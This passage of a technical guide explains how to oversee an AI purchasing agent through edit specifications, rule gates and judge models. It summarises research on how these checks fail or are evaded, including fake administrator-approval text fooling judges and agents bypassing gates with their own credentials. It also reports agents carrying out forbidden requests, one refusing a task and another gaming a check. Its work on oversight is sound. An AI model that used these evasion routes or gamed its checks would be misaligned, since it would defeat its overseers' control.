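1. **Exact preservation of named clauses.** The software keeps the exact wording of the cap, notice and termination clauses, and checks that it is still there after the edit. This doesn't catch a new sentence elsewhere saying that the cap does not apply in 2027.
2. **A limit on changed lines.** A price change should affect one line, which usually counts as two changes: one line removed and one added. The extra sentence about the cap would then exceed the limit, unless the agent put it on the same line as the price.
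3. **Comparison before saving.** The software compares the proposed version with the stored one and rejects any difference that the task doesn't allow. It has to compare hidden content, formulas and links as well as visible text. Otherwise it would miss changes like the worksheet that became visible in Codex's output.

### Version binding and the lost update

A correct edit can still destroy someone else's work. Suppose the database gives the wrong notice period for contract 117:

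1. The agent reads version 7 of the record, which has a price of 10.00 euros and a notice period of 30 days.
2. A colleague compares the record with the signed contract, corrects the notice period to 60 days and saves version 8.
3. The agent changes the price to 10.30 in its copy of version 7 and saves the whole record as version 9.

Version 9 has the right price, but the notice period is back to 30 days. Database engineers call this a lost update. Neither the person nor the agent gets an error message, and the agent will later send the notice too late.

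Version binding prevents it by making each save depend on the version the agent read. In a database, the command could be:

`UPDATE contracts SET unit_price = 10.30, version = version + 1 WHERE id = 117 AND version = 7`

After the colleague's save, no record matches both conditions, so the command changes nothing. The software should report this as a conflict. Web services can detect the same kind of conflict with a version label called an ETag. Wang and colleagues list a save with an outdated label as one of their failure types.

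After a conflict, the agent has to read version 8 and prepare its edit again. If it just changes the version number from 7 to 8 and resends the whole old record, it will still erase the correction. The software should create a fresh copy for each attempt and not let the agent supply a new version number for an old edit.

The command above changes only the price, so it would preserve the colleague's correction even without the version condition. But the condition also prevents the agent from saving a price based on outdated terms. If version 8 had instead recorded an amendment lowering the cap from 3% to 2%, the highest permitted price would be 10.20 euros and the agent's 10.30 would be wrong, even though the amendment and the command change different fields.

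### How RevGuard combines these checks

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REVGUARD*, describe a system that puts these checks into an edit specification. Its parts could look like this for the price change:

| Part | For contract 117 |
|---|---|
| Base version | Version 8 |
| What the agent may read | Price schedule, cap clause, index figure |
| What it may write | The unit price in the price schedule |
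| Files it may change | The price schedule only |
| Limit on changed lines | Two |
| Exact text to preserve | Cap clause, notice clause, expiry date, supplier's name |

RevGuard then handles the edit in five steps:

1. A language model turns the user's instruction into a draft specification.
2. In the fuller version of the system, a separate model reviews the draft. Ordinary software removes redundant restrictions, checks that the specification fits the actual files, and puts it into force.
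3. The agent prepares its edit without saving it. From then on, it can't loosen the specification.
4. In a preview, the software checks the edit against the specification. If the edit passes, it receives an identifier calculated from the base version, the specification and the edited content.
5. To commit the edit, meaning to save it permanently, the agent must present the same identifier. If anyone has changed the files since the preview, the commit fails.

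The identifier ensures that the system saves exactly what it checked. An agent can't pass the preview with one edit and then save another.

In the main test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 edited documents in LaTeX, a text format for typesetting, in 144 episodes. The researchers introduced faults, such as deleting a protected passage from the agent's prepared edit. RevGuard committed none of the faulty edits, and the agents completed 136 of the requested edits. However, the test had only 12 distinct tasks, and its faults were of the kinds that the specifications cover. It therefore supports the claim that the checks work as designed, but doesn't show how often real faults would fall outside a specification.

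Checks can miss an agent's mistakes. In three episodes, GPT-5 mini wrote a citation command incorrectly, and the document still compiled. In a later test, an agent had to change a heading but instead changed the same words in a comment above it, and the edit still complied with the specification. A purchasing agent could likewise change a delivery fee of 10.00 euros instead of the unit price. An edit specification also doesn't determine whether 10.50 is an acceptable price, which requires a separate rule on the action.

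### Why a clean merge does not show authorisation

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of saving edits on another 30 tasks, with three models and two attempts each. One was Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, which compares the original with each person's version and combines the changes. Git reports a conflict if two people changed the same lines, and otherwise the merge is "clean".

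| Method | Tasks completed | Introduced faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace a passage, with no further check | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Replace a passage, bound to its earlier content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Specification written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Specification also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

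With Git, the agents reached the merge in 176 of 180 episodes, and all 176 merges were clean, yet 123 of the introduced faults entered the documents. Git completed every task without a fault in the 36 episodes that tested only simultaneous changes, which it was made to handle. All the faults came from the other 144 episodes, where the edit changed something without permission or removed something that should have been kept.

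A clean Git merge only means that the changes don't overlap. Suppose the agent updates the price in contract 117 and deletes the cap clause, while a colleague corrects the delivery address. Git will combine all three changes without a warning. It has no record of what the agent was allowed to do, so it can't distinguish a permitted price change from a forbidden deletion. An operator who uses Git therefore also needs an edit specification to decide whether each change is permitted.

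The comparison doesn't establish that a second model is worth having. The second model's review made seven of 48 specifications in the main test more accurate and none worse, but completion stayed at 46 of 48. Completion was lower with the review in the larger comparison, which Chen and colleagues treat as descriptive because they had predicted that the reviewed setup would work every time and it failed once.

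### Specifications that are too tight

Strict specifications can block legitimate edits. In the main RevGuard test, agents completed 44 of 48 tasks with the strict specifications the researchers wrote by hand, compared with 46 of 48 with those written by a model. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that the handwritten specifications were worse, but even an expert's specification doesn't guarantee success.

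In one failure, the instruction was to replace a document's title, but the model's specification protected a longer passage that contained the old title, so the edit contradicted the specification. One agent refused to continue, and another kept the old title in a comment to satisfy the specification. Contract 117 would have the same problem if the price and the cap were in one sentence and the specification protected the whole sentence. The operator should protect only the words about the cap, or store the price as a separate field.

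Blocking an agent's work can waste effort and cause tasks to fail. *Agent Mesh* (2026) lists several such cases from a system in which agents delegate software work to each other. In one, a safeguard allowed a repair agent to read and write only the files named in an earlier diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong, and the defect was in a different file. The agent used 107 turns without an accepted change, and the system lost the component it was building.

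For frequent edits, such as index-linked price changes, a company can write one specification template and test it on old contracts. The test should include correct edits that must pass and harmful edits that must fail. A model can draft specifications for unusual edits, but the agent making an edit should not be able to approve the specification for that edit.

Protecting exact text can also preserve an error. If the record for contract 117 wrongly lists a notice period of 30 days and the specification protects that value, it will block the correction to 60. The software should send the blocked edit to a named employee, along with the reason and the next deadline it affects, so that someone can correct the record before 29 January.

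## Check each action against exact rules before it runs

Whether contract 117 allows a price of 10.50 euros is a question for a gate, which allows or rejects a tool call before it runs. As a function, it looks like this:

`gate(call, arguments, records, history) → allow, or reject with a reason`

The agent supplies the call and its arguments. The records are the company's current data, which the gate reads directly. The history lists the actions the agent has already taken. The gate contains no language model, changes no data, and always returns the same answer for the same input. It does not take claims by the agent or a supplier as input. If someone claims by email that both sides have agreed to drop the 3% cap, the gate still reads the cap from the record.

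### Three rejections in the supplier example

Suppose the supplier announces a new price of 10.45 euros, and the agent calls `set_unit_price` for contract 117 with that figure. The gate reads the current price of 10.00 euros and the 3% cap on increases, and calculates a maximum of 10.30 euros. Since 10.45 is higher, the gate rejects the call. Without the gate, the database would store 10.45, and the company would overpay by 150 euros on every 1,000 units.

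On Tuesday, 2 February 2027, the agent tries to send notice that the company won't renew contract 117. The gate reads the expiry date of 31 March and the notice period of 60 days, calculates 30 January as the last permitted day, and rejects the notice as three days late. The contract will now renew, but the rejection stops the agent from recording it as ended and ordering the same parts elsewhere. An employee can also ask the supplier that day to accept a late notice. If the gate's records wrongly listed the notice period as 30 days, it would let the late notice through.

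To check the monthly limit of 50,000 euros per supplier, the gate needs the history of earlier orders. On 5 November the agent orders parts for 30,000 euros, and on 19 November it tries to order another 30,000 euros' worth from the same supplier. Each order is below the limit, but together they come to 60,000 euros, so the gate rejects the second one.

The gate has to add each order to the total before the order goes out. If it waited for confirmation, two orders sent in the same second could both pass, because the gate would compare each with a total of zero. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that records a reservation before it runs the tool. If the tool never returns a result, the reservation stays, and the system doesn't retry the action automatically. Records can also change between the check and the write, so each save still needs its version condition.

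### What gates achieved in the airline tests

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives a written policy and tools for booking, changing and cancelling flights, but the tools don't enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists, then cancel it even if the policy forbids that. In 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

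The researchers wrote four gates, which rejected:

- cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, given the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already flown
- baggage changes with the wrong charge, or that remove bags
- changes to the number of passengers
- changes to a record the agent hasn't read

With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts at 50 tasks. In a replication with new random seeds and 750 attempts per condition, it rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

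The gate should read the records itself, as one task shows. In that task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, but in at most one in 16 without them. A supplier's email about an amendment that never happened would pose the same problem.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, a more capable model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't replicate this result, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Three tasks went worse after a gate rejected an action. Newer models have replaced both models tested, and the size of the benefit may be different for them.

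The gates also differed greatly in how often their rejections were right. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so it mostly blocked changes that the agent should have made. Even a gate whose rejections are all right may not improve results. The passenger gate was right all nine times, but only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate.

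The gates showed no benefit in two control tests. In a retail environment whose tools already enforce their own rules, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 attempts. That difference could be chance, and a bug in the gates largely explains it. In a benchmark of function calls where bad calls usually cause an error, the gate rejected nothing in 200 cases. These results suggest building simple limits into the purchasing agent's tools where possible. If the database rejects any price above the cap, the limit also applies to employees and other software.

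Two other weaknesses are that the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for, and didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The improvement also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight tasks selected because they involved this kind of failure. An operator that tests a gate only on its own worst past errors will similarly overestimate the benefit.

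### Measuring repeated success

An average of 42% could mean that an agent always succeeds at 42% of its tasks, or that it succeeds at every task 42% of the time. The first agent is much more useful, because the operator can restrict it to the tasks it does reliably. The measure pass^k helps distinguish the two. It estimates the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is:

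`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages the result over all tasks. For a task with three successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 60%. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts, and both attempts succeeded in three of them, so pass^2 is 30%. Only three attempts succeeded, so pass^4 is zero.

Without gates, GPT-4o mini scored 29.6% for one attempt but completed only 4 of the 50 tasks (8.0%) in all five attempts. With gates, it completed 13 (26.0%) in all five. Five successes in a row are still modest evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails one time in ten will succeed five times in a row 59% of the time.

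### What the agent does after a rejection

A rejection prevents a wrong change but leaves the task unfinished. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

Sankar and colleagues tested whether it helps agents if the gate explains why it blocked a call. One version told the agent only that the call had not run, and the other also named the violated rule and gave a hint. The explanation reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The share of rejected actions that agents later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

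The researchers also had software search for a permitted version of a rejected call. Of 252 rejections caused by a wrong value, it could correct 88, typically in two milliseconds. In the supplier example, it could reduce the second order from 30,000 to 20,000 euros, the amount left under the monthly limit. The search so far runs only on recorded cases, and it needs a rule about which changes preserve the user's intention, because a purchasing department that needs all the parts may have no use for two thirds of them. It's safer to tell the agent why the call was rejected, allow one more attempt, and then pass the task and its deadline to an employee.

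### Four ways to write the rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, as short Python functions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a language for rules about the order of actions. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from a policy document. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. All four groups tested their systems on versions of the same customer-service benchmark.

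| Method | Agent's model | Compliance, without and with the gate | Task success, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written functions (Reddy and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | No overall violation rate | Airline: 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Ordering rules (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks without a violation: 77.4%, 100% | Retail: 76.5%, 80.5%; airline: 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Rules compiled from a policy (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma 4 26B | Changes that broke a rule: airline 66.3%, 2.6%; retail 30.8%, 6.9% | Airline: 39.2%, 47.6%; retail: 52.4%, 50.2% |
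| Rules with proved semantics (Sankar and colleagues) | Five Qwen models | Forbidden calls that ran: at least 33, none | 72.7%, 70.9% |

The measures differ too much to rank the methods. Agent-C's 100% and LeanGuard's zero also follow from the design, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that their gates enforce. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations, which is a harder test and explains why some violations remain.

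An ordering rule in Agent-C might look like this for the purchasing agent:

`Before(send_notice(contract = c1), True, read_contract(contract = c2), c1 == c2)`

The rule requires the agent to read a contract before sending a notice under it. The `True` applies the rule to every notice. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of past calls and uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% with this method. The main drawback is that tasks take longer. With the model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

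The rules made the most difference when users tried to get around the policy. In 17 retail tasks of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the user's forbidden request five times on its own, even though its instructions included the policy, and never with Agent-C.

NOMOS, from the company Corners, saves the work of writing each rule:

1. Software splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions that people have already programmed. It does this five times.
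3. Ordinary software compares each proposed rule with the tool descriptions, and repairs or rejects rules that can't work. A vote then removes those that appeared in only a minority of the five rounds.
4. The software saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

This reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules for the airline and 53 to 5 for the retailer. The third step is essential. The model turned the instruction to identify each customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. In a separate test without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

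Once the rules exist, the gate checks each action in about three microseconds without calling a model. Part of the improvement came from the agent making fewer changes. In the airline test it made 116, compared with 353 without the gate. Most rejections were for changes the customer had not confirmed. The reduction in violations also depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate without the gate was 36.8% instead of 66.3%. Corners has not released its software, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't repeat the compilation.

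LeanGuard's proofs instead address errors in the software that evaluates the rules. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, their program allows a call only if the formal rules permit it. The proof still assumes that the records are correct and that every important call goes through the gate. An agent with its own database password could bypass it.

### Who checks that a rule matches its clause

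No proof can establish that a formal rule means the same as a sentence in a contract. In LeanGuard, a language model drafted the 45 rules and the researchers corrected them by hand. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs don't catch mistakes made at this stage. Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies themselves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules instead, and a smaller agent did equally well under both versions. But full compliance with the model's rules doesn't show that those rules matched the policy.

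Yu and colleagues also tested rules by replaying old conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The software flags any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of an agent's calls to a tool. In a telecom test, the policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The replay caught the mistake because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

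Replay is less likely to find smaller errors. One airline rule blocked every change to a basic-economy flight, including cabin upgrades that the policy permits. The researchers' separate hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. In a travel test, the policy allowed only calendar events that the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had requested some change, so an attacker's event got through. The compiler can also miss clauses. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which it had produced no rule.

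The price rule for contract 117 would have a similar gap if it checked only the 3% cap. It would allow 10.30 even if the index had risen by just 2%, which permits at most 10.20, and it would allow a second increase in the same year. To find such gaps, someone who knows the contract should write test cases from the signed text, without looking at the rule:

| Proposed action | Correct result |
|---|---|
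| Price of 10.30 after the index rose 4% | Allow |
| Price of 10.31 after the index rose 4% | Reject |
| Price of 10.30 after the index rose 2% | Reject |
| Second increase in the same year | Reject |
| Non-renewal notice on 30 January 2027 | Allow |
| Non-renewal notice on 31 January 2027 | Reject |
| Order that brings the monthly total to 50,000.00 euros | Allow |
| Order that brings it to 50,000.01 euros | Reject |

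The company should run these tests again whenever it changes a rule, and add cases when the parties amend the contract.

A rule can also match its clause and still be inadequate. In a banking test, NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or dealt with before. No money reached the attackers, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent an unrequested payment to a known recipient. The purchasing agent could make the same error with a list of approved suppliers, so the gate should also require a matching order and delivery for each payment.

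### Which policies a gate can enforce

A gate can only allow or reject an action when the agent proposes it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which policies a gate can enforce, meaning that it blocks every breach and never interferes with an agent that complies throughout. A gate can do this if every breach happens at a particular action and the gate has the facts to recognise that action before it runs.

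For the formal version, let a policy P be the set of all infinite sequences of actions that comply with it. A sequence can include steps in which nothing happens, so this covers agents that stop. A finite sequence is a bad prefix if no continuation of it belongs to P, and Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that don't begin with a bad prefix. P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P begins with a bad prefix. Let Π be the facts that the gate can look up with certainty. If at least one sequence complies with P, then:

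`A gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property, and a program that can look up Π can decide whether any finite sequence belongs to Good(P).`

Ray's main theorem covers gates whose memory consists of a fixed number of states and stored values, plus counters such as one total per supplier and month. For these gates, a program with the same kind of memory must be able to recognise Good(P).

If P is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by keeping track of the actions so far and rejecting any action that would complete a bad prefix. To prove the other direction, suppose P is not a safety property. Then some sequence breaches P without containing a bad prefix, so each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of a compliant sequence. A gate that never interferes with a compliant agent must therefore allow every action in the breaching sequence, so it doesn't enforce P.

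The monthly limit is a safety property. Once the agent has committed 60,000 euros to one supplier in November, no later action can make that sequence comply, and the gate can detect the order that would take the total over the limit.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property. If the agent pays an invoice and then does nothing, a confirmation could still follow after any number of days, so no finite sequence is a bad prefix. The gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, but rejecting the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. A system could enforce the policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate can only allow or reject an action.

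Some systems accept such rules anyway, but can only detect a breach. Agent-C has an `After` rule for duties that follow an action. It allows the action as long as the duty can still be met, and ends the session in an error state if the agent finishes without meeting it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that treats such a duty as pending and records a failure only when the session ends, after the payment has gone out.

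An operator can often replace the rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "no new payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed". Adding a deadline, such as confirmation within five days, lets software detect a breach on the sixth day. But no gate can prevent that breach, because it happens when time passes without an action. A gate also can't ensure that the notice for contract 117 is sent in time, so that duty belongs on the company's list of deadlines.

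The theorem also assumes that the gate can establish every fact in Π with certainty. It can establish a price or a date this way, but not whether a settlement offer is reasonable, because that requires judgement.

Ray also examines whether software can analyse a set of rules before anyone uses it, for example to check whether the rules can ever reject anything. No program can answer this question for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test whether each is zero. A program can answer it for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up. A monthly total that only rises fits this class. If the company deducts cancelled orders from the total, the gate still works, but Ray's guarantee that software can analyse its rules no longer applies.

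### When the gate itself breaks

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the database, or receive a value it can't read. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets the call run unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it.

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If a gate caused an error, their software recorded it and allowed the call, so that a programming mistake in a gate could not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment on how gates affect task success. LeanGuard fails closed, so an error blocks the call. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped in the customer-service tests, 72 (about 4%) involved a fault in the software that connects it to the data. Failing closed therefore has a drawback, though a small one in this test.

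A system can also fail open by accident. Suppose a rule rejects payments to suppliers on a blocked list, and the lookup fails. If the software treats the failed lookup as "not on the list", the payment goes through. LeanGuard prevents this by treating an error as a separate result from "false" and rejecting the call.

When a fact is missing, NOMOS blocks the call if the rule requires that fact, as in "pay only if the delivery has arrived", but allows it if the rule forbids something, as in "don't pay if the supplier is blocked". This mattered in Yu and colleagues' tests with the messaging service Slack. Some compiled rules checked a field called `recipient` in tools that didn't have one, so they never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the researchers corrected the rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The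 corrected rules allowed only recipients and links that the user had named, while many legitimate tasks required the agent to act on something it had read. Most of the purchasing agent's work also requires this, so its gate should check recipients against the supplier records, not the user's instructions.

None of these studies measured which choice costs less in a working business, but the supplier example allows a rough estimate. With 40 binding actions in an eight-hour day, a one-hour failure affects about five. If the gate fails closed, those five actions wait. If it fails open, they run unchecked and, at 50,000 euros per supplier, could commit up to 250,000 euros. Normally few of them would be wrong, but a supplier who discovers that an unusual character in an invoice crashes the gate could crash it deliberately to get a false invoice paid.

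Binding actions should therefore fail closed, while the agent can usually continue to look things up. Actions with deadlines need planning. If the gate breaks on Friday, 29 January and the notice for contract 117 has not gone out, the contract will renew if the company waits until Monday. Failing open would be a poor solution, since the agent might then send notices that nobody wants. The company should schedule the notice at least a week early and name an employee who can check and send it by hand.

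A gate that fails open can go unnoticed for a long time, because the operator sees no rejections, just as they would if the agent made no mistakes. The operator can test for this every day by proposing a forbidden action, such as setting a price of 10.45 on a dummy copy of contract 117, and raising an alarm if the gate lets it through.

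## Review the actions that no exact rule can decide

Suppose the supplier under contract 117 delivers late three times in the autumn of 2026. The contract lets either side end it early after a "material breach", and the agent proposes ending it. A gate can count the late days, but it can't decide whether they add up to a material breach. The agent isn't authorised to end contracts early, so it can only draft the notice and pass it to a reviewer. The reviewer can be a judge model or a person, and both make mistakes.

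### Clauses that need judgement

In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (1957), a dry cleaner had leased a neon sign for a 36-month term. Someone hit the sign with a tomato, and it also developed rust and cobwebs. The sign company ignored repeated calls to clean it, so the dry cleaner declared the contract over and stopped paying. The court found the delay irritating but not a material breach, so the dry cleaner's refusal to pay was itself a material breach. The sign company had sued for the remaining rent of $5,197.50, and the court upheld the judgment in the company's favor. A purchasing company that wrongly ends contract 117 would run the same risk.

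The court said there was "no single touchstone" for a material breach. Software can't calculate whether a breach is material from the five criteria in the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, which include how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses, whether money can make up for it, and how likely the other party is to put things right.

Promises to use "reasonable efforts" cause similar disputes. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) concerned Johnson & Johnson's promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop surgical robots after a takeover. According to Arnold & Porter's *Lessons from Johnson and Johnson v Fortis* (2026), it took a 10-day trial and an appeal to settle whether the company had kept its promise, and the trial court's judgment exceeded $1 billion.

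A model's interpretation of such wording needs testing before anyone relies on it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) used 138 items based on real insurance contracts to test whether models' interpretations stay the same when the prompt changes, and whether they match people's. It concludes that large-scale pretraining alone does not prepare models for this work.

### How often a judge is wrong

A judge's miss rate is the share of wrong actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of correct actions it stops. Judges usually give each action a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the software blocks the action or flags it for a person. A stricter threshold catches more wrong actions but also stops more correct ones. The best available trade-offs between the two rates form a curve called the frontier.

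Ray, whose theorem describes what exact gates can enforce, also applies a classical statistical result to judges. Let I be the information the judge has before the action runs, and let β be the highest acceptable miss rate:

`F(β) = lowest false-block rate of any rule that uses only I and has a miss rate of at most β`

The best rule divides the probability of the information if the action is wrong by its probability if the action is right, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough. No threshold, vote among judges or additional software can do better than F(β) with the same information. If a judge is given only the termination notice and the clause, adjusting its threshold can't make up for the missing delivery records.

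Extra information can make a model's decisions worse, even though it never makes the best possible rule worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that reviews a coding agent's actions. The judge did worse on a test of overreaching actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic therefore removed both, which also prevents the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action.

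This judge works in two stages. A quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and a slower check of the blocked actions reduced that to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the miss rate on real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%, a figure that is imprecise because there were only 52 such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A judge of contract actions could make the same mistake by treating a buyer's email telling the supplier to "sort this out" as consent.

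### What calibration can guarantee

An operator can choose a threshold that limits the miss rate, using past actions that it knows were wrong. In a standard version of the method, the judge scores n such actions, and the operator takes the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

`(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a`

Here m is the number of those actions the judge would miss, and a is the highest acceptable miss rate. The average miss rate will then be at most a, even with a small sample, if future wrong actions are of the same kind as past ones. To keep the risk of any miss in a job of H actions below δ, the operator can set a to δ/H.

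The guarantee does not cover false blocks, so a judge that blocks everything satisfies it. With small samples, blocking everything may be the only way to satisfy it. To guarantee a miss rate of 5%, the operator needs at least 19 known errors, because with 18 the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the judge misses none of them. The purchasing agent makes about 0.8 errors a day, so collecting 19 takes about 24 working days. Keeping the risk below 5% over a job of ten actions requires 199 known errors, which would take about a year to collect.

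Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. The probability that a judge scored a random malicious instruction higher than a random ordinary one ranged from 66% to 86%. When Ray set the target miss rate at 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked all the instructions. Each calibration used only about half of the 35 malicious instructions, which is too few for that target. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The instructions were short texts without the context of a real tool call, so these figures don't predict how a judge would do on contracts.

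The guarantee also fails if someone manipulates what the judge reads. When Ray added a short sentence claiming an administrator's prior approval, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. A supplier could try the same thing by writing that the head of purchasing has already agreed.

### Why blocking changes what comes next

Ray also proves that a judge's error rates on recorded actions can't show how well it will work in use, because two agents can behave identically until the judge blocks an action. One then stops, while the other proposes a new forbidden action. For example, a purchasing agent that can't get a 5,000-euro concession approved might propose two of 2,500 euros.

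Ray ran 949 test episodes with and without a judge. A strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a more lenient judge, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, but this drop could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient judge, and 22 succeeded only with it. An operator should therefore test the agent with the judge running, in addition to scoring old actions.

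### How many errors get past both reviewers

Suppose a judge reviews all 40 of the purchasing agent's daily actions that pass the gate, and flags suspicious ones for staff. On average, 0.8 of these actions are wrong and 39.2 are right. The judge misses 10% of the wrong actions and flags 5% of the right ones:

- It flags 0.72 wrong actions and misses 0.08.
- It also flags 1.96 correct actions, for a total of about 2.7 flags a day. About 27% of them are real errors.
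- Staff catch 80% of the flagged errors and approve the other 0.14.
- Together with the 0.08 that the judge missed, about 0.22 errors a day get through, or roughly one a week instead of four.

Halving the judge's miss rate to 5% would reduce the remaining errors to 0.19 a day, while halving the staff's miss rate to 10% would reduce them to 0.15. In this example, it's better to improve the staff's review than the judge.

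The threshold also determines how much work staff have. The other two rows below assume different thresholds for the same judge:

| Threshold | Judge's miss rate | False-flag rate | Flags a day | Share that are real errors | Errors a day that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4% | 20% | 8.6 | 9% | 0.19 |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 2.7 | 27% | 0.22 |
| Lenient | 30% | 1% | 1.0 | 59% | 0.35 |

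The strict threshold triples the work and prevents only about one more error every five weeks. It would let through more errors than the middle threshold, 0.34 a day, if the extra flags made staff less careful and they caught 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%.

Larger operations have far more flags than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its internal agents' work a week, and that people review about 50.

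### How carefully people approve requests

The assumption that staff catch 80% may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

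If purchasing staff caught only 13.6% of flagged errors, about 0.70 of the 0.8 daily errors would get through, and the review would be nearly useless. There are reasons to expect staff to do better. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support making the judge its default. Purchasing staff would take almost four weeks to receive 50 flags. People also look harder at larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

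Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the command would do.

Asking less often does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond the task.

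| Who decides | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant sets rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% |

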